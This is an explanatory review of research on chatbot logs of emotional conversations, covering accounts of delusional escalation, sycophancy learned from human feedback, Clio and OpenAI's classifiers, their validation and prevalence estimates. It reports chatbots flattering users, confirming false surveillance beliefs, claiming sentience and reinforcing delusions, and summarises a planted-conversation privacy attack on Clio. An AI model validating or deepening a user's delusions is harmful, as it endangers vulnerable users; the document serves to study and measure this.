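# Turn-by-Turn Dynamics of Emotional Conversations in Large-Scale Chatbot Logs

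## What do these studies examine, and why does the order of turns matter?

People write to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about grief, break-ups, loneliness and illness, and a few write about delusional beliefs. Since 2025 AI companies and university researchers have analysed logs of these conversations in bulk, using language models to label messages for features such as the user's mood or whether the chatbot agrees with the user. They want to know how an emotional conversation develops from one message to the next. Much of the work addresses a dispute that the logs might settle, about whether the harm in a harmful conversation comes from the user, from the chatbot, or from each reinforcing the other.

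The dispute has reached the courts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers later complaints, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, on a variety of grounds. In *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, CBS News reports on a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The sequence is more complicated in the complaint covered by Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, because the man, who has bipolar disorder, already had intense delusions when he shared them with ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot then drove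 him deeper into them, so the case depends on the effect of its replies.

### Three accounts of escalation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that colleagues went to lunch without them, and asks whether this was deliberate. Forty messages later, the user is sure the colleagues are plotting against them. Researchers use the term "escalation" for such a rise in distress, distortion or delusional content, and they explain it in three ways.

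On the user-driven account, the chatbot only echoes a suspicion that was already growing and would have grown whatever it replied. This account has some historical support, since people worked radio, television and satellites into their delusions long before chatbots existed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, considers it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily and that heavy use then worsens their condition. If the user-driven account is right, each new element of the plot should appear in the user's messages before the chatbot repeats it. The chatbot's replies should also not improve a forecast of the user's next message that already takes the user's earlier messages into account.

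The chatbot-driven account reverses the order. The chatbot introduces the plot, claims to be conscious, or tells the user they have made a historic discovery, and the user takes up the idea. New elements should then appear first in the chatbot's replies, with little sign of them in the user's earlier messages. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) relays two terms from the psychiatric literature. A chatbot acts as a "catalyst" when symptoms emerge in a previously healthy person and as an "amplifier" when it worsens existing symptoms.

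In the feedback-loop account, the user and the chatbot influence each other. An endorsement from the chatbot makes the user's next message more extreme than the user's own history would predict, that message draws a stronger endorsement, and the exchange escalates. Either side can start the process, so who introduced an idea is a separate question from who kept it going, though the lawsuits tend to merge the two.

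The order of messages can be evidence against any of these accounts, but it cannot prove one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which presents a statistical test of the loop, explains why. Causes come before effects, so if the chatbot's statements influence the user, they should help to predict what the user writes later. But something outside the log, such as a week without sleep, could produce the same pattern. An experiment that assigned vulnerable people to more or less agreeable chatbots would provide better evidence, but it would be unethical.

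Users can also raise a suspicion by asking a question, as in the lunch message. If the chatbot answers yes, a classifier that looks for assertions will mark the reply as the first statement of the suspicion, even though the user had already raised it.

The order of turns gives far more information than the end of a conversation does. Many safety tests grade only a chatbot's final reply, and Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that this misses when risk first appears and how it builds. One of their examples is journalist Kevin Roose's long session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, in which the disturbing material came late. Microsoft concluded that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone and temporarily capped their length.

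### What a log contains and what the chatbot sees

A chatbot log records messages in order. Each message from either party is a turn, and a user's message and the reply to it form an exchange. The log does not record the user's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write much the same words while one is agitated and rigid and the other is settled and open to doubt. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Careful researchers therefore refer to expressed sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, and make no claim about how the user feels.

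Unlike a person, a language model does not remember the conversation between turns. According to Anthropic's technical guide *Context windows*, the input for each new reply contains all the previous messages plus the latest one, and the reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn. So if the chatbot agrees in its second reply that the colleagues are plotting, that agreement is part of the input for all later replies and can influence them even if nobody repeats it.

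Two exceptions complicate the reading of logs. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, the software can replace the older turns with a summary, which may drop details. Many products also keep memory notes. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes how Claude writes a note in one conversation and the application inserts it at the start of the next. A researcher who has only the second conversation may think the chatbot introduced a strange idea that the user had supplied in the first. The donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) pose a similar problem because they lack the settings that users and platforms had given each character.

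### Human feedback and sycophancy

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust it towards replies that people prefer, in part through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate sample replies, and the developer trains a separate preference model to predict such ratings. The preference model's scores serve as the reward while the chatbot trains further. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

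The weakness of training a chatbot on user ratings is that people like to hear that they are right. The chatbot can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts warrant, because validation pleased the raters at the time, whether or not it served them later. Ratings from many users can shape the next version of the chatbot, so approval can also lead to escalation across versions, more slowly than within a single conversation.

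Researchers broadly agree on what sycophancy is but measure it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of these measures: agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in a personal quarrel, support for their political views, and failure to question how they frame a request for advice. Moore and colleagues use six labels, one of which covers replies that summarize what the user just said to show understanding, something counsellors also do. A high rate of sycophancy means something different under a broad definition than under a narrow one.

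### The "technological folie à deux"

The best-known version of the feedback-loop account is in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper in *Nature Mental Health*. *Folie à deux* ("madness of two") is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

They argue that human and chatbot habits combine to strengthen a user's beliefs. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, reason towards comforting conclusions, and attribute minds to things that talk. Chatbots tend to validate users, sound confident whether or not they are right, and adapt to whatever role the conversation suggests. In their account, a user voices a worry, and the chatbot affirms it in the tone of a knowledgeable outsider. The user becomes more certain and expresses that certainty in the next message,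 which becomes part of the conversation history and pushes the chatbot's next reply further in the same direction. Meanwhile, the user may grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the friends who would have questioned the belief.

To show that such a loop can occur, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both parties in 300 conversations of ten turns. The simulated users started with varying degrees of paranoia, and the simulated chatbots followed one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Every conversation opened with a version of the lunch complaint, and another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. In the preprint of the same title (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and paranoia in a user message predicted paranoia in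 the chatbot's reply (0.450), after controlling for each party's own earlier ratings.

This is weak evidence about people. The "user" was a language model, which by design bases its replies on everything earlier in the conversation, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage the paranoia. They acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and that nobody knows how common the loop is in real use.

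Critics also object to the name. In the classical description, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to a close companion who has none. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, so the comparison is more figurative than accurate. It adds that current diagnostic manuals no longer list the condition as a separate category. This objection weakens the label more than the theory, because the loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe requires only that a chatbot can play a character who holds a belief. They use "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for that ability.

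### Three kinds of log data

Testing these accounts takes real conversations, and researchers get them in three ways.

AI companies can sample all their traffic, including conversations that nobody rated or complained about. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and kept 131,484 that were affective, meaning that they were driven by an emotional or personal need. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million. Both studies used Clio, a tool that labels and summarises conversations so that staff need not read them. Of these sources, only such samples can show how common a pattern is, because they include the many conversations that go well. However, they treat each conversation separately, so a belief that grows over three months of daily chats appears as ninety unrelated conversations.

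Thumbs data consist of conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down. They link what the chatbot wrote to whether the user liked it, but why people click is mostly unknown. Sharma and colleagues, who follow Claude ratings over a year, warn that a change in who gives feedback could produce a trend by itself.

Donated logs are full chat histories that users or their families give to researchers. Moore and colleagues collected them from 19 people through an online survey, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them. Researchers could read these conversations message by message, across months. But the sample is highly selected, because every donor reported harm and the team set aside logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how often the same replies did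 other users no harm. The sample also includes only episodes that the user or a relative came to see as harmful. The nineteen logs that Mehta and colleagues analyse come from the same channels and contain almost the same number of messages, so the two papers amount to two analyses of the same evidence and do not independently confirm each other.

| Data | Size | Selection | Access | Can show | Cannot show |
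|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of all traffic | 4.5 million conversations (Anthropic); 1.5 million (Sharma and colleagues) | The company draws from ordinary use | Company researchers, mostly through labels and summaries | How common a pattern is; the usual course of one conversation | Change across one person's many conversations; life afterwards |
| Thumbs data | A year of Claude ratings, late 2024 to late 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Users decide whether to rate | The company that receives the ratings | Which conversations raters approve of | Rates among all users; long-term benefit |
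| Donated logs | 19 people, 4,761 conversations, 391,562 messages (Moore and colleagues) | People who report harm come forward | Academic researchers, in full text | The order of messages over weeks and months | How common harm is; what happens to similar users who come to none |

No data source has both the breadth of company traffic and the depth of a donated chat history. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with outside researchers, which would narrow this gap.

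### The main studies in order

Dates matter here because chatbots change quickly. In the collection of Moore and colleagues, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times over. The main studies, with some related work, are:

- **March 2025:** OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish paired studies of emotional use of ChatGPT.
- **June 2025:** Anthropic examines affective conversations with Claude.
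- **July 2025:** Dohnány and colleagues post the preprint of their feedback-loop theory.
- **January 2026:** Sharma and colleagues study disempowerment in Claude conversations, that is, the risk that users come away with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that are not their own.
- **March 2026:** Moore and colleagues label the donated logs message by message.
- **April 2026:** Mehta and colleagues model the influence between user and chatbot in donated logs.
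- **April 2026:** Anthropic publishes a study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance.
- **June 2026:** *When Chatbots Accommodate* audits companion chatbots in conversations with vulnerable users.
- **August 2026:** *DelusionEval* (2026) turns real conversation histories into a test for newer chatbots.
- **September 2026:** Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyse 185 written reports of harm that the Human Line Project gathered.

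## How can researchers measure emotion and distortion in chats they do not read?

AI companies hold far more conversations than their staff could read, and many contain things users would not want a stranger to see. Researchers therefore use LLM classifiers. They give a language model a conversation and a question about it, such as whether the chatbot pushes back, and count the answers. Most published figures on emotional conversations in company traffic are counts of this kind, so their accuracy depends on both the classifier and the question.

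### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this work. The system samples conversations and extracts "facets" from each, meaning attributes such as language, number of turns or topic. Ordinary code can count turns. To identify the topic, a small, cheap model writes a short summary and is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. A long conversation about colleagues who went to lunch without the user might become "the user asked whether colleagues had excluded them on purpose".

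Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm sorts these into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers choose k, which can be many thousands. A larger model then reads a sample of summaries from each group, writes a title and a description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. The lunch conversation goes into a cluster with a title like "interpret conflicts with coworkers", and the analyst sees only the title, the description and some statistics. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, which helps explain why these studies are so large.

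Clustering shows what people talk about, but a study of harm also needs to grade the conversations. In their disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues added two steps before clustering. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened 1,499,397 conversations and discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three cover the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four cover "amplifying factors": treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

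Anthropic's 2025 study of affective conversations also screened first, using a classifier to remove conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as an advertisement for a coaching business (*Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"*, 2025). Other classifiers sorted the rest by type and answered yes-or-no questions about them. To check coverage, the team separately asked Claude which conversations in a sample of 116,015 mattered emotionally to the user. The affective categories had captured 86% of these. The remainder often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which the team had left out on purpose.

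Some estimates in the disempowerment study deserve less trust than its direct grades because they rely on descriptions of conversation clusters. For instance, to estimate how often replies distorted reality through flattery or false precision, Sharma and colleagues had Opus 4.5 label the cluster descriptions, then weighted the results by cluster size. For reality distortion, 132 descriptions represented 7,200 conversations. A conversation therefore counts as flattery if its cluster's description mentions flattery, regardless of what the conversation itself contains. The researchers also noticed during development that the descriptions did not always match the transcripts.

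### How well the safeguards protect users

Clio protects privacy with four imperfect safeguards, which offer no mathematical guarantee. The model that summarises chats has instructions to omit private information, and so does the model that describes the clusters. Clio also drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group, such as the staff of a 15-person business. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, but found it hard to apply to free text.

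To test these barriers, the team had the auditing model score 5,000 Claude conversations for private information at successive stages of processing. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

That test looked for accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examined a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio, using synthetic medical chats. An attacker who planted crafted conversations could often make the cluster descriptions reveal a target's medical history, and the auditing model missed major leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and listed further safeguards it was exploring. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that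 opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers, and reported that hired testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the testers' audit did not consider attackers among those researchers or their acquaintances.

Privacy protections also remove detail. Because Clio sets a minimum cluster size, a delusion that only three users share will never form its own cluster, although a classifier can still count it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is unsuited to finding rare but serious events. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size, can trace results to individual accounts, and allows a few authorised employees to read flagged conversations.

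### OpenAI's classifiers for each side of the conversation

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 prompted classifiers on two levels. Five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence on the chatbot. Twenty sub-classifiers check for more specific cues. Twelve of them apply to user messages (does the user seek emotional support, or prefer the chatbot to people?) and six to the chatbot's messages (does it use a pet name, or claim to be sentient?). The other two apply to an exchange (does either side propose or accept a title such as "girlfriend"?).

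Each sub-classifier belongs to one or more top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns "yes". Otherwise the software records a "no" for it automatically. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but if all of a sub-classifier's top-level classifiers wrongly return "no", it never runs and whatever it would have detected is missed. When a sub-classifier does run on a message, it receives the earlier messages as context but classifies only the last one, as "yes", "no" or "unsure". Its instructions exclude fiction the user asked for.

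Separate labels for the user and the chatbot are valuable in the dispute over who drives escalation because they distinguish a user who asks for affection from a chatbot that volunteers it. The severity grades of Sharma and colleagues separate the two less clearly. Their definition of severe reality distortion requires the chatbot to confirm or fabricate something false, but it also lists the user's rarely objecting as a key feature. The same chatbot replies can therefore receive a lower grade when the user argues back. That makes sense for estimating risk to the user, but researchers cannot tell from the grade whether the chatbot's behaviour or the user's acceptance came first.

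OpenAI analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations by putting each whole conversation into a single query instead of labelling it message by message. The results therefore show which side displayed a cue, but not when in the conversation it appeared.

### Why long conversations collect more labels

In its standard form, EmoClassifiersV1 marks a conversation as positive if a sub-classifier flags any message in it, so longer conversations offer more chances for a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false label in a conversation of n messages is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5 messages, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. People who write more would therefore look more emotional even if they were not.

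Phang and colleagues tested a correction. They assume that a standard conversation has at least K messages, and ask how often a random draw of K labels from the conversation would include a positive one. For a conversation with N labels, of which m are positive, the score is

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If K is 10, one positive label among 100 earns a score of 0.10 instead of 1, and five earn about 0.42. Conversations shorter than K keep their score of 0 or 1. When the team applied this to conversations from its controlled trial, the overall pattern across levels of use held, but the heaviest users scored lower relative to the rest. The study reports unadjusted scores unless it notes otherwise.

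The correction is useful as a check, but it should not replace the original score, because it discounts a true label as heavily as a false one. If a user writes once that they cannot cope without the chatbot, that matters as much in a conversation of 100 messages as in one of ten. The correction also ignores order, so ten positive labels at the end of a conversation count the same as ten scattered through it, although only the cluster at the end suggests escalation.

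Sampling can favour long conversations too. Tamkin and colleagues describe one method that draws random chatbot replies and keeps the conversation around each, so a conversation with 100 replies is much more likely to be sampled than one with two. Their other method draws conversations directly and gives each the same chance, so a rate "per conversation" means something different under each method. Long conversations are also harder to summarise. Reviewers who checked 200 of Clio's summaries by hand judged 96% accurate. The main failures were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

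### How often classifiers agree with people

For the 2025 study of affective conversations, Anthropic's team used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, to revise its definitions and prompts until Claude and the human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. Three raters then labelled 100 Claude conversations that users had shared with the company, for instance through feedback or bug reports. Claude's labels matched theirs in 93.9% of cases for content creation, 89.8% for pushback and 84.3% for the type of conversation.

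These are raw agreement rates, which can flatter a classifier when one answer is much more common than the other. If a tenth of the 100 conversations had contained pushback, a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The 89.8% is hard to interpret without kappa, which is 0 for a classifier that always outputs "no" and 1 for perfect agreement.

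The team also used standard collections of labelled text to test the classifier that rates expressed sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. It matched 92.4% and 84.1% of the labels on two sets of film reviews. On tweets with three possible labels, it matched 67.6%, compared with 73.4% for the best published system. Many of the mismatches came from a difference in definition, because Anthropic's classifier rates the tone of the wording rather than the writer's opinion of the subject. That definition suits a study of mood, but film reviews and tweets are poor substitutes for emotional conversations, such as those about a break-up.

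In the disempowerment study, one person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus 4.5 chose the same grade 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe". An estimate of how many conversations are severe depends on the exact boundary, and 22% of the labels were off by one level. Because there was only one human grader, researchers also cannot tell how often two people would have agreed.

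Sharma and colleagues tested their screener on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It kept about 88% of those that the full classifier labeled moderate or severe on at least one scale. This figure compares one model with another, so a conversation that both misclassified does not count as a miss.

The high agreement rates in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) also come from comparing models with each other. The study searched 100,000 WildChat conversations for cases in which the chatbot failed the user and the user did not complain. It used 50 labels for the chatbot's behaviour, such as implicit refusal, and 13 for the user's, such as frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first labelled individual turns, then judged each conversation from a short report of those labels. They agreed on 94% of the final judgments about failure (kappa 0.84),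 compared with 86% (kappa 0.62) when both read the raw transcripts. Some of the higher agreement arose because both models worked from the same report. The figures show that the procedure is consistent, but not that a person would reach the same verdict.

A very small test sample can also mislead when researchers use it to revise their prompts. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, compared their own labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten WildChat conversations for each attribute they wanted to measure. Accuracy began at 56%, and they rewrote the prompts until it reached 100% on the same conversations. That score is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations, because the prompts were revised to fit the ones tested.

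| Study | What the classifier labelled | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Content creation; pushback; conversation type | Human raters, 100 conversations | 93.9%; 89.8%; 84.3% agreement |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severity on seven scales | One person, 50 conversations | 74.3% exact; 96.3% within one level |
| Sharma and colleagues | Relevance (the screener) | The full classifier, 5,000 conversations | About 88% of relevant conversations kept |
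| Potts and Sudhof | Whether and how the chatbot failed | A second model, 10,000 conversations | 94% agreement; kappa 0.84 |
| Shao and colleagues | 17 attributes of working conversations | The researchers, ten conversations each | 56% before revision, 100% after |

Phang and colleagues checked each of their classifiers on a small set of internal examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of individual conversations. In support, they point out that the labels correlate with what users said about themselves in a survey. The other studies lack this kind of independent evidence.

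### Rare labels and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags if what it detects is rare. Suppose 1,200 of 1.5 million conversations, or 0.08%, contain severe distortion. If the classifier catches 90% of these, a rate invented for illustration, it correctly flags 1,080. The number of wrong flags depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 1,498,800 conversations.

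| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Apparent rate of severe distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 150 | 1,080 | 12% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,499 | 1,080 | 58% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 14,988 | 1,080 | 93% | 1.07% |

A false-positive rate of 1% would be excellent for most purposes, but here only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. A validation set of 50 or 100 conversations is too small to distinguish between these rows. If a classifier made no false alarms on 100 harmless conversations, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need roughly 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

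The published results limit how high the false-positive rate could be. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only 0.076%, which rules out the bottom two rows. They argue similarly that if their classifiers of actualized disempowerment (signs that harm has already occurred) were prone to false alarms, the classifiers would have produced many of them in so large a dataset.

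But a low number of flags does not show that the flags are right. A true rate of 0.03% with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce almost the same total, and about 65% of the flags would be wrong. People could measure this directly by reading a random sample of flagged conversations from ordinary traffic and counting the mistakes, but privacy rules make that difficult. The 50 conversations in the human check came from user feedback, with extra severe cases added on purpose, so their mix of cases differs greatly from that of ordinary traffic.

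The screener probably reduces false alarms if it removes 93% of conversations before the full classifier runs. With about 110,000 conversations left, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce around 1,090 wrong flags instead of 14,988. But the remaining conversations are also the hardest to judge, so the error rate among them may be higher. Many of the mistakes would be near misses, such as a moderate case graded as severe.

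False positives distort comparisons less if they are equally common in every group or period compared. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and no missed cases, a true doubling from 0.08% to 0.16% would look like a 44% rise, from 0.18% to 0.26%. Comparisons can mislead when the error rate changes along with the thing being studied. For example, if a classifier sometimes mistook fiction for delusion and more people began writing fiction, delusions would appear to become more common.

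### What a single conversation leaves out

Sharma and colleagues could not link conversations from the same user, so they treat their rates of actualized disempowerment as a probable lower bound. A user might send a message that Claude drafted, regret it a week later, and say so in a new conversation or not at all. Anthropic's sample of affective conversations averaged no more than 1.15 per user in any category. A few heavy users therefore cannot have driven the results, but the sample contains almost nothing about what the same person wrote in later conversations.

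OpenAI's study shows that a company can track users over time without reading what they write. Phang and colleagues attached labels to internal user identifiers and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of the chatbot, for three months. They kept the labels but did not store the text for the study. With these labels, researchers can see whether a user seeks support more often in the third month than in the first. They would need the text to tell whether a suspicion from January returned in March in a more elaborate form.

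Labeling a whole conversation can also hide the order of events within it. Anthropic's pushback classifier gives each transcript a single label for whether Claude resists or refuses anything the user says or asks. The label is "yes" whether Claude objected in its second reply or its fortieth, and whether it questioned a belief or declined to write something explicit. Researchers can use these labels to measure how common pushback is, but not to learn what the user did in response.

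### Can outsiders check the results?

In all this work, companies are studying their own products, with their own models, on data that outsiders cannot inspect. They have a commercial interest in reassuring results, and outsiders don't know which analyses they chose not to publish. They have published some unflattering findings, including cases in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance. This suggests that they aren't simply hiding bad results, but it doesn't show that the rates they report are accurate.

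A subtler problem would remain even with complete honesty, because the grader may share the chatbot's biases. In the week that Sharma and colleagues studied, about 62% of conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model from the same family did the grading. If similar training has led both models to treat warm agreement as good support, the grader may miss the replies that researchers want to find. Potts and Sudhof used graders much more capable than the chatbots in their transcripts, and argue that this makes failures easier to detect. They concede that researchers cannot do this when monitoring the newest models in real time. A company could regrade old conversations once it had a better model, but Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited period.

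The companies have mainly responded by publishing their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released their classifier prompts, and Sharma and colleagues said they did so to allow comparisons between providers. Anyone can now criticise the definitions, run the classifiers on WildChat or on donated logs, and compare the labels with human judgment. These tests can show how well the classifiers work, but they cannot verify the companies' reported figures, because outsiders still cannot run the prompts on the original conversations and the results depend partly on which model runs them.

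Partnerships between AI companies and universities have given outside researchers only a limited role in analysing chat logs. In the OpenAI and MIT study, OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and analysed the ChatGPT traffic, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions and shared the work on the controlled trial. Shao and colleagues at Stanford had more control over the questions in their study of how people work with Claude. They designed the labels, Anthropic ran Clio on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, and the Stanford team drew its own conclusions. Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, a filter that might matter more in a study of distress than in one of office work. The Stanford team received 891 clusters with descriptions and statistics, which they acknowledge do not allow them to examine how individual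 conversations develop.

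## How common are emotional conversations, and who has them?

Emotional conversations are a small share of chatbot traffic, but a much larger share of people have had one. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective. In surveys that Moore and colleagues cite, 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for social companionship.

### Why 2.9% and 6% do not show growth

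The 2.9% figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of about 4.5 million conversations. Most of the affective conversations involved interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%. Anthropic attributes the low rate of romantic or sexual roleplay to training Claude to discourage it.

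These figures exclude content creation and any roleplay in which the user sent fewer than four messages, but the counselling category includes some mental health professionals who wanted help with clinical paperwork. The sample covered text conversations by adults on Free and Pro accounts, and Anthropic cautions that apps built for companionship may show very different patterns.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of users sought guidance. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left 639,000. Among these, they found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

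The two studies measured different things, so we can't conclude that emotional use doubled. Someone who writes about grief without asking for advice could count as affective in the first study but not as seeking guidance in the second. The second study would also include someone asking which debt to pay off first, who probably wouldn't count as affective in the first. Health accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Relationship guidance was therefore only about 0.7% of the 2026 sample. Filtering for unique users also gives less weight to people who open Claude many times a day. If they use it mainly for work, the filter alone would raise the share of personal conversations.

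To measure growth, researchers would have to apply the same definition at both dates. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) does this for posts on a Reddit forum and finds that the share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. That rise could reflect a change in what people post about as well as in how they use the chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses participants' chat histories and finds that they treated ChatGPT as a companion less often than as an assistant or advisor, but that they gradually did so more often. Both results suggest growth, though neither shows how fast emotional use is growing across all users.

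### Users, conversations and messages

Emotional conversations can make up a larger share of all conversations even when fewer users have them. If 100 users each have 50 conversations a week and ten of them bring up a personal problem once, 10% of users have an emotional conversation, but only 0.2% of the 5,000 conversations are emotional. If instead one user brings up personal problems in all 50 of their conversations and nobody else does, the share of users falls to 1% and the share of conversations rises to 1%.

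OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates of the shares of users and messages that show possible signs of three serious problems. The technology newsletter Platformer converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
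|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

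A weekly rate does not show how many people are affected over a year. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share could range from 0.07%, if they are the same users every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different users each week. The low figure would suggest a small group with lasting illness, and the high figure many people with brief episodes.

OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers raise some false alarms, because stricter ones would miss too many real cases. If the classifier for psychosis or mania wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 70% of its flags would be mistakes. Missed cases would lower the estimated share of users who show these signs.

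The estimates also cover only what users write, so they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesirable replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rates in ordinary traffic, so outsiders cannot work out how many poor replies remained. Replies are also hard to judge, and the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

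These appear to be OpenAI's most recent estimates of this kind. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rate, about 700,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This assumes the rate stayed the same, although both the models and the users changed.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

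The OpenAI and MIT study followed individual users, so it can show how unevenly people use ChatGPT for emotional purposes. Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode because they expected live speech to encourage such use. Starting in late 2024, they added each day's 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept them in it until the study ended. A random sample of voice users served as the control group.

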